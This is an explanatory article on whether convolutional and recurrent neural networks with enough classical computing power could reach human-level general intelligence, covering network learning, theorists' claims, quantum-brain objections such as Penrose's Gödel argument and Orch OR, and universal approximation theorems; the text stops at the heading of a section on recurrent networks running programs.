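# Whether convolutional and recurrent neural networks with enough classical computing power can reach human-level general intelligence

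## The networks, the claim and its premises

Convolutional and recurrent neural networks are two families of machine-learning systems. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filter at every position of its input, which suits it to images. A recurrent network (RNN) reads a sequence step by step and carries a fixed-size memory, its state, from one step to the next, which suits it to speech and text. Some researchers have argued that, with enough ordinary computing power, these networks could match or exceed human thinking in every area. Others answer that they learn too inefficiently, or that they are the wrong kind of system for general reasoning. The dispute continues, although these networks no longer lead the field. Since 2017, most progress towards general-purpose AI has come from a different design, the transformer.

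### How a network learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without the non-linear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums.

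Before training, a network's weights are random and its outputs are useless. Training needs examples and an error measure, which is a single number for how far the outputs are from the right answers. Take a network with one weight w, which predicts w × x. If x is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w will lower the error. Gradient descent moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8, the prediction rises to 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Real training repeats this over many examples and uses a procedure called backpropagation, which calculates the slope for every weight at once by passing the error backwards through the layers.

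The *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, a lay explanation on the blog Cold Takes, contrasts this search with fitting a straight line, where a computer can calculate the two best parameters directly. Deep networks have no comparable shortcut, and gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to find the best weights. A network can therefore have the expressive power for a task, meaning that some setting of its weights would do it, even if training never finds that setting. Learnability concerns whether training does find it.

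### Convolution, recurrence and attention

Suppose the input is the row 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7 and the filter is the pair (−1, 1). The filter gives −1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 0 for the first two numbers. Sliding it along one place at a time produces 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, and the 5 marks the jump in the row. The same filter would pick out edges in the brightness values of a photograph. Training sets the −1 and the 1. The filter uses the same two weights along the whole row, whereas a layer with a separate weight for every pairing of six inputs and five outputs would have thirty. Because the weights are shared, an edge detector that the network learns in one corner of an image works in every other corner. The drawback is that each output depends only on neighbouring inputs, so distant parts of an image usually influence each other only after several layers.

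A simple recurrent network follows one rule at every step:

h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + U x_t)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state after that step, W and U are tables of weights that stay the same throughout the sequence, and f is the non-linear function. If every quantity is a single number, f is left out, W is 0.5 and U is 1, then the inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 produce the states 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. The first input still affects the later states, but its effect halves at each step.

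The error signal changes in a similar way as it travels back through the steps in training. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, about 0.003% of it is left after a hundred steps; if each step multiplies it by 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA and a persistent advocate of recurrent networks, calls this the "Fundamental Deep Learning Problem". In *On Learning to Think* (2015), he dates its discovery to work in his own laboratory in 1991.

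Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM) in 1997 as a remedy for fading error signals. Its now standard form adds a separate memory cell and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. One gate sets how much of the old cell content to keep, another how much new content to add, and the third how much of the cell to output. When the keep gate is 1 and the add gate is 0, the content passes through any number of steps unchanged, and the error signal can travel back along the same path without fading. The memory still has a fixed size, however long the sequence is.

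A transformer drops that restriction. Each position in a text produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The network compares the query at the current position with the keys at all earlier positions, turns the match scores into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values. This operation, called attention, lets the network use a name from three thousand words back when it processes the word "she", without carrying the name through every position in between. However, the store of keys and values grows with the text, and the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of its length. A recurrent network does the same amount of computation at every step, but it must select what to keep before it processes the later text that determines what is needed. In training, a transformer can process all positions of a text at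 once, whereas the recurrent rule above must compute each state from the one before it, which leaves much of a modern parallel chip idle.

### What the claim means by computing power and intelligence

Classical computation is whatever an ordinary digital computer can do, without quantum effects or uncomputable physics. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers (rounded ones, in practice). The filter above has only two weights but needs 15 FLOP to process its row, because each of the five outputs takes two multiplications and an addition. Training compute is measured in total FLOP, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern puts the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 transformer language model, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

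Human-level general intelligence here means the ability to learn and do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. Writers use different standards for it. In a 2017 interview with the consultancy BCG, Schmidhuber asked for agents that cope with "basically arbitrary, initially unknown environments". Gwern's test is text prediction, and he sees no good reason to deny that a model understands if it predicts the next character as well as a person does for every string. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, talks of "a country of geniuses in a data center", which goes well beyond one person's abilities. A system might pass Gwern's test without ever having controlled a body, so passing it would not show that the system meets Schmidhuber's standard.

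### Five premises and three readings

The argument for the claim usually starts from the brain, a physical object that already has general intelligence. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. The brain's work is classically computable, at least in every respect that matters for thinking.
2. Convolutional or recurrent networks can represent that work, so that some setting of their weights would reproduce it.
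3. The computation needed is affordable.
4. Training can find suitable weights with realistic amounts of data and computation.
5. Performance keeps rising with scale, far enough to reach the human level.

These premises establish different things. Computability and representation together establish only that a suitable network exists mathematically. If the brain turned out to use uncomputable physics, the argument from the brain would fail, but a network might still reach human level in a different way. To show that somebody could build such a network, advocates also need the premises that enough computing power is attainable and that training can find the solution. The premise about scale is included largely because nobody can prove learnability for anything as broad as general intelligence. Advocates instead point to the trend that larger networks with more training have kept getting better.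 This trend is evidence, but it directly covers only measured error on particular tasks, and extending it to general intelligence is extrapolation.

The claim also has three readings, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. Saying that human-level intelligence in such a network is *possible in principle* implies very little about engineering. Gwern remarks that plenty of algorithms are universal in some theoretical sense, with the "minor catch" that they would need computers bigger than the universe. Calling it *feasible* means that people could achieve it with money, chips, electricity and data they can actually obtain. Calling it the *best route* compares it with transformers, hybrid models that mix recurrence and attention, or methods not yet invented. A proof that recurrent networks are universal computers supports possibility but leaves feasibility open. The objection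 that they waste computation may settle which route is best, but it has no bearing on possibility, and it bears on feasibility only if the waste is large enough to put the total computation out of reach.

### Who has held the claim

Schmidhuber has stated the case for recurrent neural networks (RNNs) most directly. In a 2015 report, he argued that a general problem solver must be able to run arbitrary problem-solving programs, so the controller of a robot or artificial agent must be a general-purpose computer, and that recurrent networks "fit this bill". "The weight matrix of an RNN is its program," he wrote. A feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, has no memory of earlier inputs, so it fails when the right action depends on something it can no longer observe. In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, he compared recurrent networks to general-purpose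 computers and feedforward ones to "mere calculators". His proof of recurrent networks' generality, given in an interview with the website Serious Science, is that a few neurons can form a NAND gate, a basic logic element, and a network of NAND gates can emulate the microchip in a laptop.

That argument is about what a network can represent, and Schmidhuber recognised that learning is a separate problem. In the 2015 report, he concedes that real brains remain far superior in many ways, and that for tasks such as control from raw video the space of possible weight settings is "simply too large" for direct evolutionary search. Much of his work has gone into making the search more efficient. In *One Big Net For Everything*, Schmidhuber (2018) proposed a single recurrent network, named ONE, that would keep learning skills without losing old ones. A copy of ONE first learns a new task, by slow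 trial and error if no teacher is available. Gradient descent then trains ONE itself to reproduce the copy's recorded inputs and outputs, along with recordings of the skills ONE already had. He hopes that compressing many skills into one set of weights will force the network to find what they share, so that it learns each related skill faster than the last.

He uses the term broadly, though. In what he calls "sloppy but convenient terminology", recurrent networks include those that control an external memory and LSTMs with a convolutional front end. Some of his claims about RNNs therefore apply to machines with more than a fixed-size state.

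In the Scientific American essay, he put the largest LSTMs of the day at about a billion connections. Computing was getting ten times cheaper every five years, so in 25 years the same money would buy 100,000 times as many connections, or 100,000 billion, the scale of the human cortex. He told BCG that even with no further algorithmic breakthroughs, running existing methods at larger scale on faster hardware would yield many superhuman results. But he wrote in the essay that LSTM by itself is "not sufficient for a true AI", because it learns from a teacher's answers, and he described it as a component of systems that set their own goals and experiments. His forecast of connection counts also covers only what will be affordable, not whether anyone can train a network of that size.

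In the same year as Schmidhuber's first report, Cannell (2015) presented a version closer to neuroscience in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He described the brain as a general computer that programs itself. His universal learning machine has three ingredients: a prior over possible programs, an initial utility function (a measure of how good outcomes are), and a general learning algorithm. On this view, almost everything else in an adult mind is learned. Cannell likened each module of the cortex to "a general purpose RNN" with local connections, and noted that convolutional networks share this layout but usually lack recurrence. He concluded that artificial general intelligence could arrive around the time engineers can train networks with roughly the brain's computing power, measured in neurons and synapses. He also warned that a small universal learner is as general as a planet-sized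 one in theory, but that in practice differences in quantity can become qualitative.

Cannell's best evidence was a set of rewiring studies. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues redirected the visual pathways of ferrets into the auditory cortex, which then developed feature detectors typical of visual cortex and supported a somewhat inferior form of sight. Some blind people who navigate by clicking and listening for echoes process the sounds in cortex that normally serves vision. A commenter under Cannell's post objected that specialised regions turn up in the same places across people and even across species, that nobody had clear evidence that the brain uses anything like backpropagation, and that people learn from far fewer examples than deep networks do. Cannell held that the rewiring results were decisive evidence against innate task-specific circuitry, at least in the cortex, but agreed that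 backpropagation is not biologically plausible. The ferret study shows that cortex is flexible about what it learns from, but not that an artificial recurrent network trained by gradient descent has whatever makes cortex such a good learner.

Ten years on, Cannell's company Vast.ai declared his thesis validated in *A Decade Later* (2025). The company is hardly neutral, and much of the decade's progress came from transformers. That progress supports the idea that general learning plus scale can achieve a lot, but it is weaker evidence about recurrence.

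Gwern's essay, written after the release of GPT-3, bases the argument on scale rather than on the brain. His strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a scalable architecture "like self-attention or convolutions", they can train ever larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally", because that behaviour is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks at once. In the weak version, which he attributes to the laboratory DeepMind, scale matters but researchers must still invent the right algorithms module by module. His evidence came from a transformer, and he only conjectured about recurrent networks: "Even RNNs probably would've worked", since transformers seemed to him mostly just more efficient. He granted that large recurrent networks cost much more to train. He therefore accepts that recurrent networks could do it but does not recommend them,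 which is consistent only if the different readings of the claim are kept separate. He also wrote that the hypothesis could have failed if there had been too little text, if the models had needed to be absurdly large, or if the architecture had levelled off at poor performance whatever its size. GPT-3 persuaded him that none of this had happened so far.

Amodei gives architecture even less weight. In 2017 he wrote an internal document titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, from early 2026, he said he still holds the hypothesis. His list of what matters has seven entries, none of which is the type of network: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items about numerical stability. This gives at most indirect support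 to convolutional and recurrent networks, since a network that trains slowly or unstably fails to meet conditions on Amodei's own list.

Some critics of the claim deny that the necessary computing power is within reach. Dettmers (2015), for example, argued that neuroscientific findings raise estimates of the brain's computing power by many orders of magnitude. Others deny that more of the same training will produce general reasoning. Some critics, as in *Foom & Doom 1*, accept the brain as proof that a general learning method exists and expect that method to come from a new paradigm.

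### From leading design to component

In 2015, Schmidhuber and Cannell were generalising from the most successful systems of the time. Convolutional networks on graphics chips had won a series of image-recognition contests and had matched or beaten people on some benchmarks. LSTM held records in speech recognition and other sequence tasks. By Schmidhuber's count in the Scientific American essay, LSTM used almost 30 percent of the computing power for running neural networks in Google's data centres in 2016, and Facebook was using it for 4.5 billion translations a day in 2017. Each network was trained for one narrow task, but no rival design did better across so many tasks.

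Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and within a few years it had replaced LSTM in language work and taken over much of computer vision. Because transformers are easier to train in parallel, laboratories could use far more data and computation to train a single model. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, showed how capable such a model could be. The section "Whether performance keeps rising with computing power" discusses how well recurrent networks would have done with the same data and computation.

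Recurrence then returned as linear recurrence, in which a layer's new state is a linear function of the old one, without the non-linear f. Because linear steps can be combined in any grouping, a chip can compute them in parallel during training, which removes the main practical handicap of the older networks. Developers now commonly combine these layers with fewer attention layers in hybrid models. AI21 Labs' Jamba (2024) has one attention layer for every seven recurrent ones, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) has one for every three. The recurrent layers reduce memory use on long texts, and the attention layers look up exact details that a fixed-size state may have lost.

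Those two designs are public, but the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, do not publish the full designs of their strongest models. Outsiders therefore cannot say how much recurrence or convolution these models contain. The models' successes are good evidence about what gradient descent can do at large scale, but much weaker evidence about what convolutional or recurrent networks can do.

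## Whether the brain does anything a classical computer cannot

The argument from the brain rests on the premise that an ordinary computer could, in principle, do whatever the brain does when it thinks. Most objections to this premise are based on quantum mechanics, and they often conflate three claims: that the brain uses quantum effects, that it performs quantum computation, and that it does something no computer of any kind can do.

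### Quantum effects, quantum computation and uncomputable physics

The brain uses quantum effects, since quantum theory explains every chemical bond. In *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum*, Gassab, Adams and colleagues (2026) also regard tunnelling, in which a particle passes through an energy barrier instead of over it, as well supported in some enzymes. None of this is a problem for the premise. In *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006) point out that the transistors in an ordinary computer depend on quantum effects too, but engineers design them so that individual quantum events don't affect the calculation. They think neurons are similar, in that a quantum event may open an ion channel and affect exactly when one neuron fires, but such variation is just noise at the level of the whole brain.

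The name "quantum cognition" adds to the confusion. Researchers in this field use the mathematics of quantum theory to model human judgement, for example to explain why people's answers depend on the order of the questions. They do not assume any quantum processes in the brain, as *Bayes or Heisenberg* (2025) notes.

The claim that the brain performs quantum computation is much stronger. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a superposition, or combination, of 0 and 1. A full description of n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers, one for each pattern of zeros and ones. A classical computer can simulate a quantum computer by storing all these numbers and updating them at every step. The physicist David Deutsch described the first universal quantum computer and showed that it computes exactly the same functions on whole numbers as a classical one (Deutsch, 1985, *Quantum theory, the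 Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*). The difference is in how much time and memory they need. Describing 10 qubits takes 1,024 numbers, 50 takes about 10^15, and 300 takes more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Shortcuts exist for simulating some quantum computations, but nobody knows one that works for all of them.

If the brain were a large quantum computer, a classical machine could in principle reproduce its work, but might need an impractical amount of computing power. Only uncomputable processes in the brain would undermine the argument that a classical machine could do this at all.

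### The Church–Turing thesis and its physical version

People sometimes answer the claim about uncomputable processes by citing the Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a finite table of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A computation is effective if it follows a finite number of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper and without any insight. Because the thesis covers only such methods, it does not imply that a Turing machine can simulate every physical object, including the brain.

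Deutsch proposed a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It states that a universal computing machine that works by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist in finite form. A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate the systems of classical physics, because their quantities vary continuously and no finite string of symbols can record them exactly. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer on quantum computing, suggests requiring only that the machine simulate a system to any desired degree of approximation.

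For a brain, an approximation should be enough. Litt and colleagues cite evidence that recording the time of each nerve impulse to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information in a neuron's signals. Even in the barn owl's hearing, which is exceptionally precise, the figure is in microseconds. Further decimal places would mostly describe noise. A simulation that left them out would eventually drift away from the particular brain it started from, but it could still think as well as that brain does. (The separate argument that nobody could build a model of so complex a system comes up in "Whether training can find the right network".)

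Deutsch stressed that his principle is a claim about nature, not a theorem. Turing proved that no Turing machine can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A physical device that could do so is logically possible, and Deutsch explained that one could be tested by running the programs on an ordinary computer. If a program stops after the device has classified it as endless, the theory behind the device is wrong. Nobody has found such a device. Deutsch also argued that, as far as physicists know, a universal quantum computer could simulate every real finite system, and a classical computer can simulate the quantum one. This is good evidence that the brain is computable, but it would no longer hold if physicists discovered new physics that is not computable.

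### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that such physics must exist, because human mathematicians can do something no computer can. They start from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never derives a contradiction, and sound if everything it derives is true. In its basic form, the theorem is that no sound system of arithmetic can derive every arithmetical truth (Wrigley, in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*).

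For a suitable system F, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence, G(F), that encodes the statement "F cannot derive G(F)". If F derived G(F), the sentence would be false and F would be unsound. So if F is sound, it cannot derive G(F), and G(F) is true. Adding G(F) as an axiom does not make the system complete, because the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence.

Any computer program that produces mathematical statements corresponds to a formal system of this kind. The argument against computers then runs as follows:

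1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's arithmetical reasoning.
2. The mathematician's reasoning is sound, so F is sound.
3. By Gödel's theorem, G(F) is true and F cannot derive it.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning, and so can see that G(F) is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore establish something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

One reply is that step 2 fails because people are inconsistent. Mathematicians do make mistakes, but Penrose answers that he means an idealised mathematician who reasons without errors. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts this in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). He thinks that relying on human error alone would concede too much, by suggesting that people can recognise Gödel sentences only because their reasoning is unsound.

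Chalmers himself objects to step 4. F can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, but it cannot prove that F is consistent. The mathematician can conclude that G(F) is true only by knowing that F is sound, and if F is as complicated as a brain, there is no reason to expect that a person could tell this by examining F. The mathematician could instead reason, "I am sound, and I am F, so F is sound," but people cannot discover by introspection which formal system describes them. A brain scan might reveal it, but the mathematician would then be using information from outside F, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent F from proving G(F) with outside help.

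In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose argued that people could recognise F as sound after all, because F would consist of axioms and rules, and mathematicians would hardly rely on axioms they could not see to be true or rules they could not see to be valid. Chalmers objects that this treats the mind as a tidy theorem-proving program. A simulated brain or a neural network might instead take in a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no". Logicians can convert any such program into an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but one of those rules may be as complicated as the whole program. The objection is especially relevant to recurrent networks, whose millions of weights are not rules that anybody could check one by one.

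Penrose's book also contains a subtler argument, which does not require anyone to identify F. The mathematician reasons: "Suppose I am F. Then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that I am F. So G(F′) is true. F′ cannot derive G(F′), yet I have just derived it from the same supposition. So I am not F." Chalmers found no obvious mistake in this reasoning and traced the problem to the mathematician's certainty of being sound. Building on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he showed that this certainty alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not the mind is a computer. The contradiction comes from a statement S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". A sound reasoner cannot believe S, because believing it would make it false. A reasoner who is certain of being sound can work this out, concludes that S is true, and so believes it.

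Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction arises only if people trust their own judgment about every kind of statement. He restricts this trust to statements of the form "this particular computation never stops". S does not have that form, so the contradiction does not arise. He gives the example of an imaginary reasoner that judges all statements of that form correctly and can consistently believe that it does.

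The reply works for that reasoner, but Penrose has defined it as something no computer could be. A computable reasoner's Gödel sentence, by contrast, is a statement that a particular computation, the search for a contradiction among the reasoner's own theorems, never stops. A sound computer of this kind therefore cannot be certain of its own soundness, even with Penrose's restriction. Whether human mathematicians have that certainty is still disputed. Penrose thinks they must, since the point of a proof is to produce belief. But mathematicians could rely on their methods because the methods have worked well and seem right on reflection, and a computer could have that kind of confidence too. The argument therefore shows neither that thought is uncomputable nor that it is computable. AI proofs of famous conjectures (see "Whether such networks can reason about unfamiliar problems") do not settle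 the matter either, because Penrose's claim is about everything people could in principle establish.

### Microtubules and decoherence

Quantum computing does not give Penrose what he needs, because a quantum computer can compute only what a classical one can. He therefore proposes a change to quantum theory itself. In his account, a superposition of two arrangements of matter collapses into one of them without outside interference after about t = ħ/E_G, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E_G is a gravitational energy that grows with the mass involved and the distance between the two arrangements. He proposes that the result is neither random nor computable.

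Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process occurs in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders about 25 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide that form part of a cell's internal scaffolding. Their walls are made of a protein called tubulin, which can take different shapes. In their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulins enter a superposition of shapes and compute together until the superposition collapses, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that the theory originally assumed 25 milliseconds per collapse, to match a 40-hertz brain rhythm, which required about 2 × 10^10 tubulins. Since 2014 its proponents have also considered collapses after only 10^-7 seconds, which would require about 10^15 tubulins.

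The main physical objection is decoherence. When surrounding particles bounce off an object in a way that depends on its position, they carry away information about that position, and a superposition of different positions stops having any observable effect. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) estimates how quickly this would happen in the brain. About a million sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires. If the neuron were both firing and not firing, all of these ions would be both inside and outside a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick, and a single collision between one of them and another ion or a water molecule would reveal which side of the membrane that ion was on. Each ion has such a collision about every 10^-14 seconds, so with a million ions the superposition would last about 10^-20 seconds.

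Tegmark considered a travelling kink in a microtubule's electrical polarisation that was in a superposition of two places at once. The influence of the nearest ion alone would destroy this superposition in about 10^-13 seconds. Neural processes take between 10^-3 and 10^-1 seconds, at least ten billion times longer. He added that a longer-lived quantum process elsewhere in the brain could not make consciousness itself quantum, because the process would decohere as soon as it affected the neurons. This does not rule out a process that computes in isolation and then passes on its result, as laboratory quantum computers do.

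In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed that neurons are unlikely to be in superpositions of firing and not firing, but said that Tegmark had analysed the wrong microtubule model. In Orch OR, the superposed positions of the atomic nuclei differ by about the width of a nucleus, roughly seven orders of magnitude less than Tegmark assumed. With corrections for this separation, the distribution of charge in tubulin and the electrical properties of the surrounding fluid, their calculation gave the superpositions a lifetime of 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They also noted that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions shorter-lived as the temperature falls, the reverse of what physicists observe. They calculated that the lifetime rises to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds if a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and keeps the nearby water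 ordered.

The criticism weakens Tegmark's figure for microtubules, but it does not establish the longer one. Even the corrected estimate is at least ten times too short for neural processes, and only the hypothetical shielding would make it long enough. Later calculations also disagree. *Quantum Models of Mind*, from 2004, gives 10^-9 seconds for interactions with ions and 10^-16 seconds for interactions with electric dipoles. Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, obtain about 10^-6 seconds from a model in which the inside of a microtubule acts as a shielded cavity. They think this could support quantum computation, but they do not adopt Penrose and Hameroff's account of consciousness. The estimates for microtubules span some fifteen orders of magnitude, so measurements would do more to settle the question than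 further models.

### What the experiments have found

Supporters believe that some measurements now back their view. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, cites evidence that anaesthetics act on microtubules, that quantum effects occur in microtubules at room temperature, and that the living human brain contains a large-scale entangled state. In such a state, many particles share correlations that classical physics cannot explain.

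Some of the evidence on anaesthetics comes from rats, which were harder to anaesthetise after receiving epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules. Ma and Wang report that a later study in mice broadly replicated the effect with other drugs. These results suggest that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but they do not show that the effect is quantum, because microtubules also have ordinary functions, such as carrying materials through the cell.

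Optical experiments test for quantum behaviour more directly. Researchers excited tryptophan, a light-absorbing component of tubulin, in isolated microtubules. The energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres, further than standard models of random hopping easily explain, and anaesthetics shortened the distance. Others found that large networks of tryptophan emit ultraviolet light cooperatively. Gassab and colleagues caution that a more structured form of classical hopping may reproduce some of the apparently long-range transport. In the simulations in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026), irregularities in structure and energy broke long-range coherence into small patches. Moving energy a few nanometres in a laboratory sample does not show that billions of proteins in a living brain compute together.

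The claim about entanglement in the human brain rests on magnetic resonance scans by Christian Kerskens and colleagues. They found small signals in time with the heartbeat and attributed them to entangled nuclear spins, the magnetic moments of atomic nuclei. A critic replied that the brain's pulsing with each heartbeat could produce similar signals by classical means. According to Ma and Wang, no independent team has published a peer-reviewed replication.

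Another proposal, by the physicist Matthew Fisher, relies on phosphorus nuclear spins, which might stay entangled for much longer inside calcium phosphate clusters. Nobody has observed such entanglement, and Gassab and colleagues cite models in which the proposed chemistry produces it inefficiently. In an experiment on anaesthetised mice, two calcium isotopes with different nuclear spins had the same effect, although one would expect different effects if Fisher is right. Xenon isotopes seem to differ in strength as anaesthetics, but a better-understood kind of spin chemistry might explain that.

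Orch OR's largest gap is that entanglement of microtubules across the brain "has yet to be proven", as the supporting paper *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* acknowledged in 2025. Another supporting paper, *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, proposes a useful test of the prediction that anaesthetics reduce the cooperative light emission reversibly, and more so at higher doses. A positive result would strengthen the link between anaesthesia and quantum effects, but it would not show that microtubules compute anything, let alone something uncomputable.

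### Whether AI would need a quantum computer

There are also reasons to doubt that evolution would have produced a quantum computer in the brain. Litt and colleagues point out that a quantum computer needs error correction but can't use the simple classical method of keeping spare copies, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. The known alternatives are elaborate. Microtubules are also found throughout the plant and animal kingdoms, so the theory needs to explain why brains compute with them but plants do not. Quantum computers are known to be much faster than classical ones only on certain problems, such as factoring large numbers, which people are bad at.

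A better argument for quantum hardware concerns the computation needed to copy the brain in detail. A participant in the online discussion *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* suggested that the strongest case would start from quantum chemistry, where the computation needed for exact simulation grows exponentially with the number of atoms, but expected acceptable approximations to exist. The argument also applies only to reproducing a brain molecule by molecule. An artificial network needs to match what the brain achieves, which it can do without simulating the chemistry unless the brain gains a large advantage from quantum computation.

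### Behaviour and consciousness

The argument about intelligence requires only that a computer reproduce how the brain learns, solves problems and acts. Much of the quantum literature is instead about why it feels like anything to be a person. Chalmers separates what it takes to simulate the brain's physical activity from what it takes to produce consciousness and what it takes to explain it. The view that a computer could simulate all of the brain's activity and still not be conscious is compatible with the premise. Penrose's view contradicts it, because he believes that the physical activity behind awareness is impossible to simulate.

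Quantum physics does not obviously help explain consciousness either. Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should give rise to experience any more than computation should. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) treats consciousness and intelligence as separate in principle, but finds that many proposed signs of consciousness overlap with features that general intelligence requires. Its illustrative calculations put the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness at anywhere from below 1% to about 80%, depending on which theories one favours and how one reads the evidence.

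## What these networks can represent in principle

If the brain's work is computable, the next premise is that some setting of a convolutional or recurrent network's weights would reproduce it. Mathematicians have proved strong theorems of this kind, but each requires something to be unlimited, such as the number of units, the number of layers or the numerical precision.

### Universal approximation

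The best-known theorem is about networks with one hidden layer, which is a layer of units between the input and the output. Such a network computes

f_N(x) = c_1 σ(a_1·x − b_1) + … + c_N σ(a_N·x − b_N)

Here x is a list of d input numbers, N is the number of hidden units, σ is the non-linear function, and a_k·x is a weighted sum of the inputs. Training sets the values of a, b and c.

Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let ε be any error greater than zero. By the universal approximation theorem, there is a number of units N and a setting of the weights for which f_N(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε for every x in the set. *Mathematics of Data Science*, a 2026 textbook, credits George Cybenko with one of the founding versions, for S-shaped σ. Later work extended the theorem to almost any σ that is not a polynomial, as Zhou (2018) explains in *Universality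 of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Polynomials fail because a sum of degree-three polynomials, for example, never has a degree higher than three.

Suppose f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 1, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each hidden unit can then bend the network's graph at one point. Ten units can bend it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, giving ten straight pieces that join points on the curve. The largest error is 0.0025, and twenty units would cut it to a quarter of that. The theorem doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen range. At x = 10, for example, the ten-unit network outputs 18.1 instead of 100.

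The network can also be narrow and deep. According to *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), each layer needs only two more units than the total number of inputs and outputs, if there is no limit on the number of layers.

The theorem doesn't say how large the network must be. Other results give upper bounds, but these can be enormous. Zhou cites a classical result for functions of d inputs with r continuous derivatives, in which the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−r/d), where N is the number of units. With 100 inputs and two derivatives, guaranteeing half the error takes 2^50 (about 10^15) times as many units. Such guarantees have to cover the function in the class that is hardest to approximate, and a particular function may need far fewer units. The theorem also gives no method for finding the weights, which "Whether training can find the right network" covers.

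### The theorem for convolutional networks

The classical theorem assumes that every hidden unit can have its own weight for every input, but a convolutional network uses small, shared filters. Zhou proved that a deep enough convolutional network can still approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set to within any chosen error everywhere in the set. His proof covers networks in which every filter has s + 1 weights, where s is at least 2 and at most the number of inputs, and each layer is s numbers wider than the one before. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer, with a separate weight for each position.

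The proof relies on the equivalence between several short filters applied in a row and one long filter. Applying the filter (1, 1) twice gives the same result as applying (1, 2, 1) once, just as (1 + z)(1 + z) = 1 + 2z + z². Every polynomial with real coefficients splits into factors of degree one or two, so short filters can build any long one. A stack of them can therefore compute any weighted sum of the whole input. Zhou sets the constants in the early layers so that no value is negative and σ changes nothing. σ takes effect in the last layer, which acts as the hidden layer in the classical theorem.

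The separate output weights let the network tell positions apart. Without some way to do this, a convolutional network responds to a shifted input with a shifted output, so it cannot represent a function that depends on where something is. Adding zeros around the edges of the input also marks positions, and *Universal Approximation Property of Fully Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero Padding* (2022) proves universality for networks that do this.

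The survey *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that no single depth is enough for all continuous functions. Zhou gives a much better size estimate for very smooth functions, with the number of weights needed for a given error growing only in proportion to the number of inputs. But the required smoothness also grows with the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the function must have more than 52 orders of well-behaved derivatives, and there is no obvious reason why judgements about photographs should be that smooth.

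### How a recurrent network can run any program

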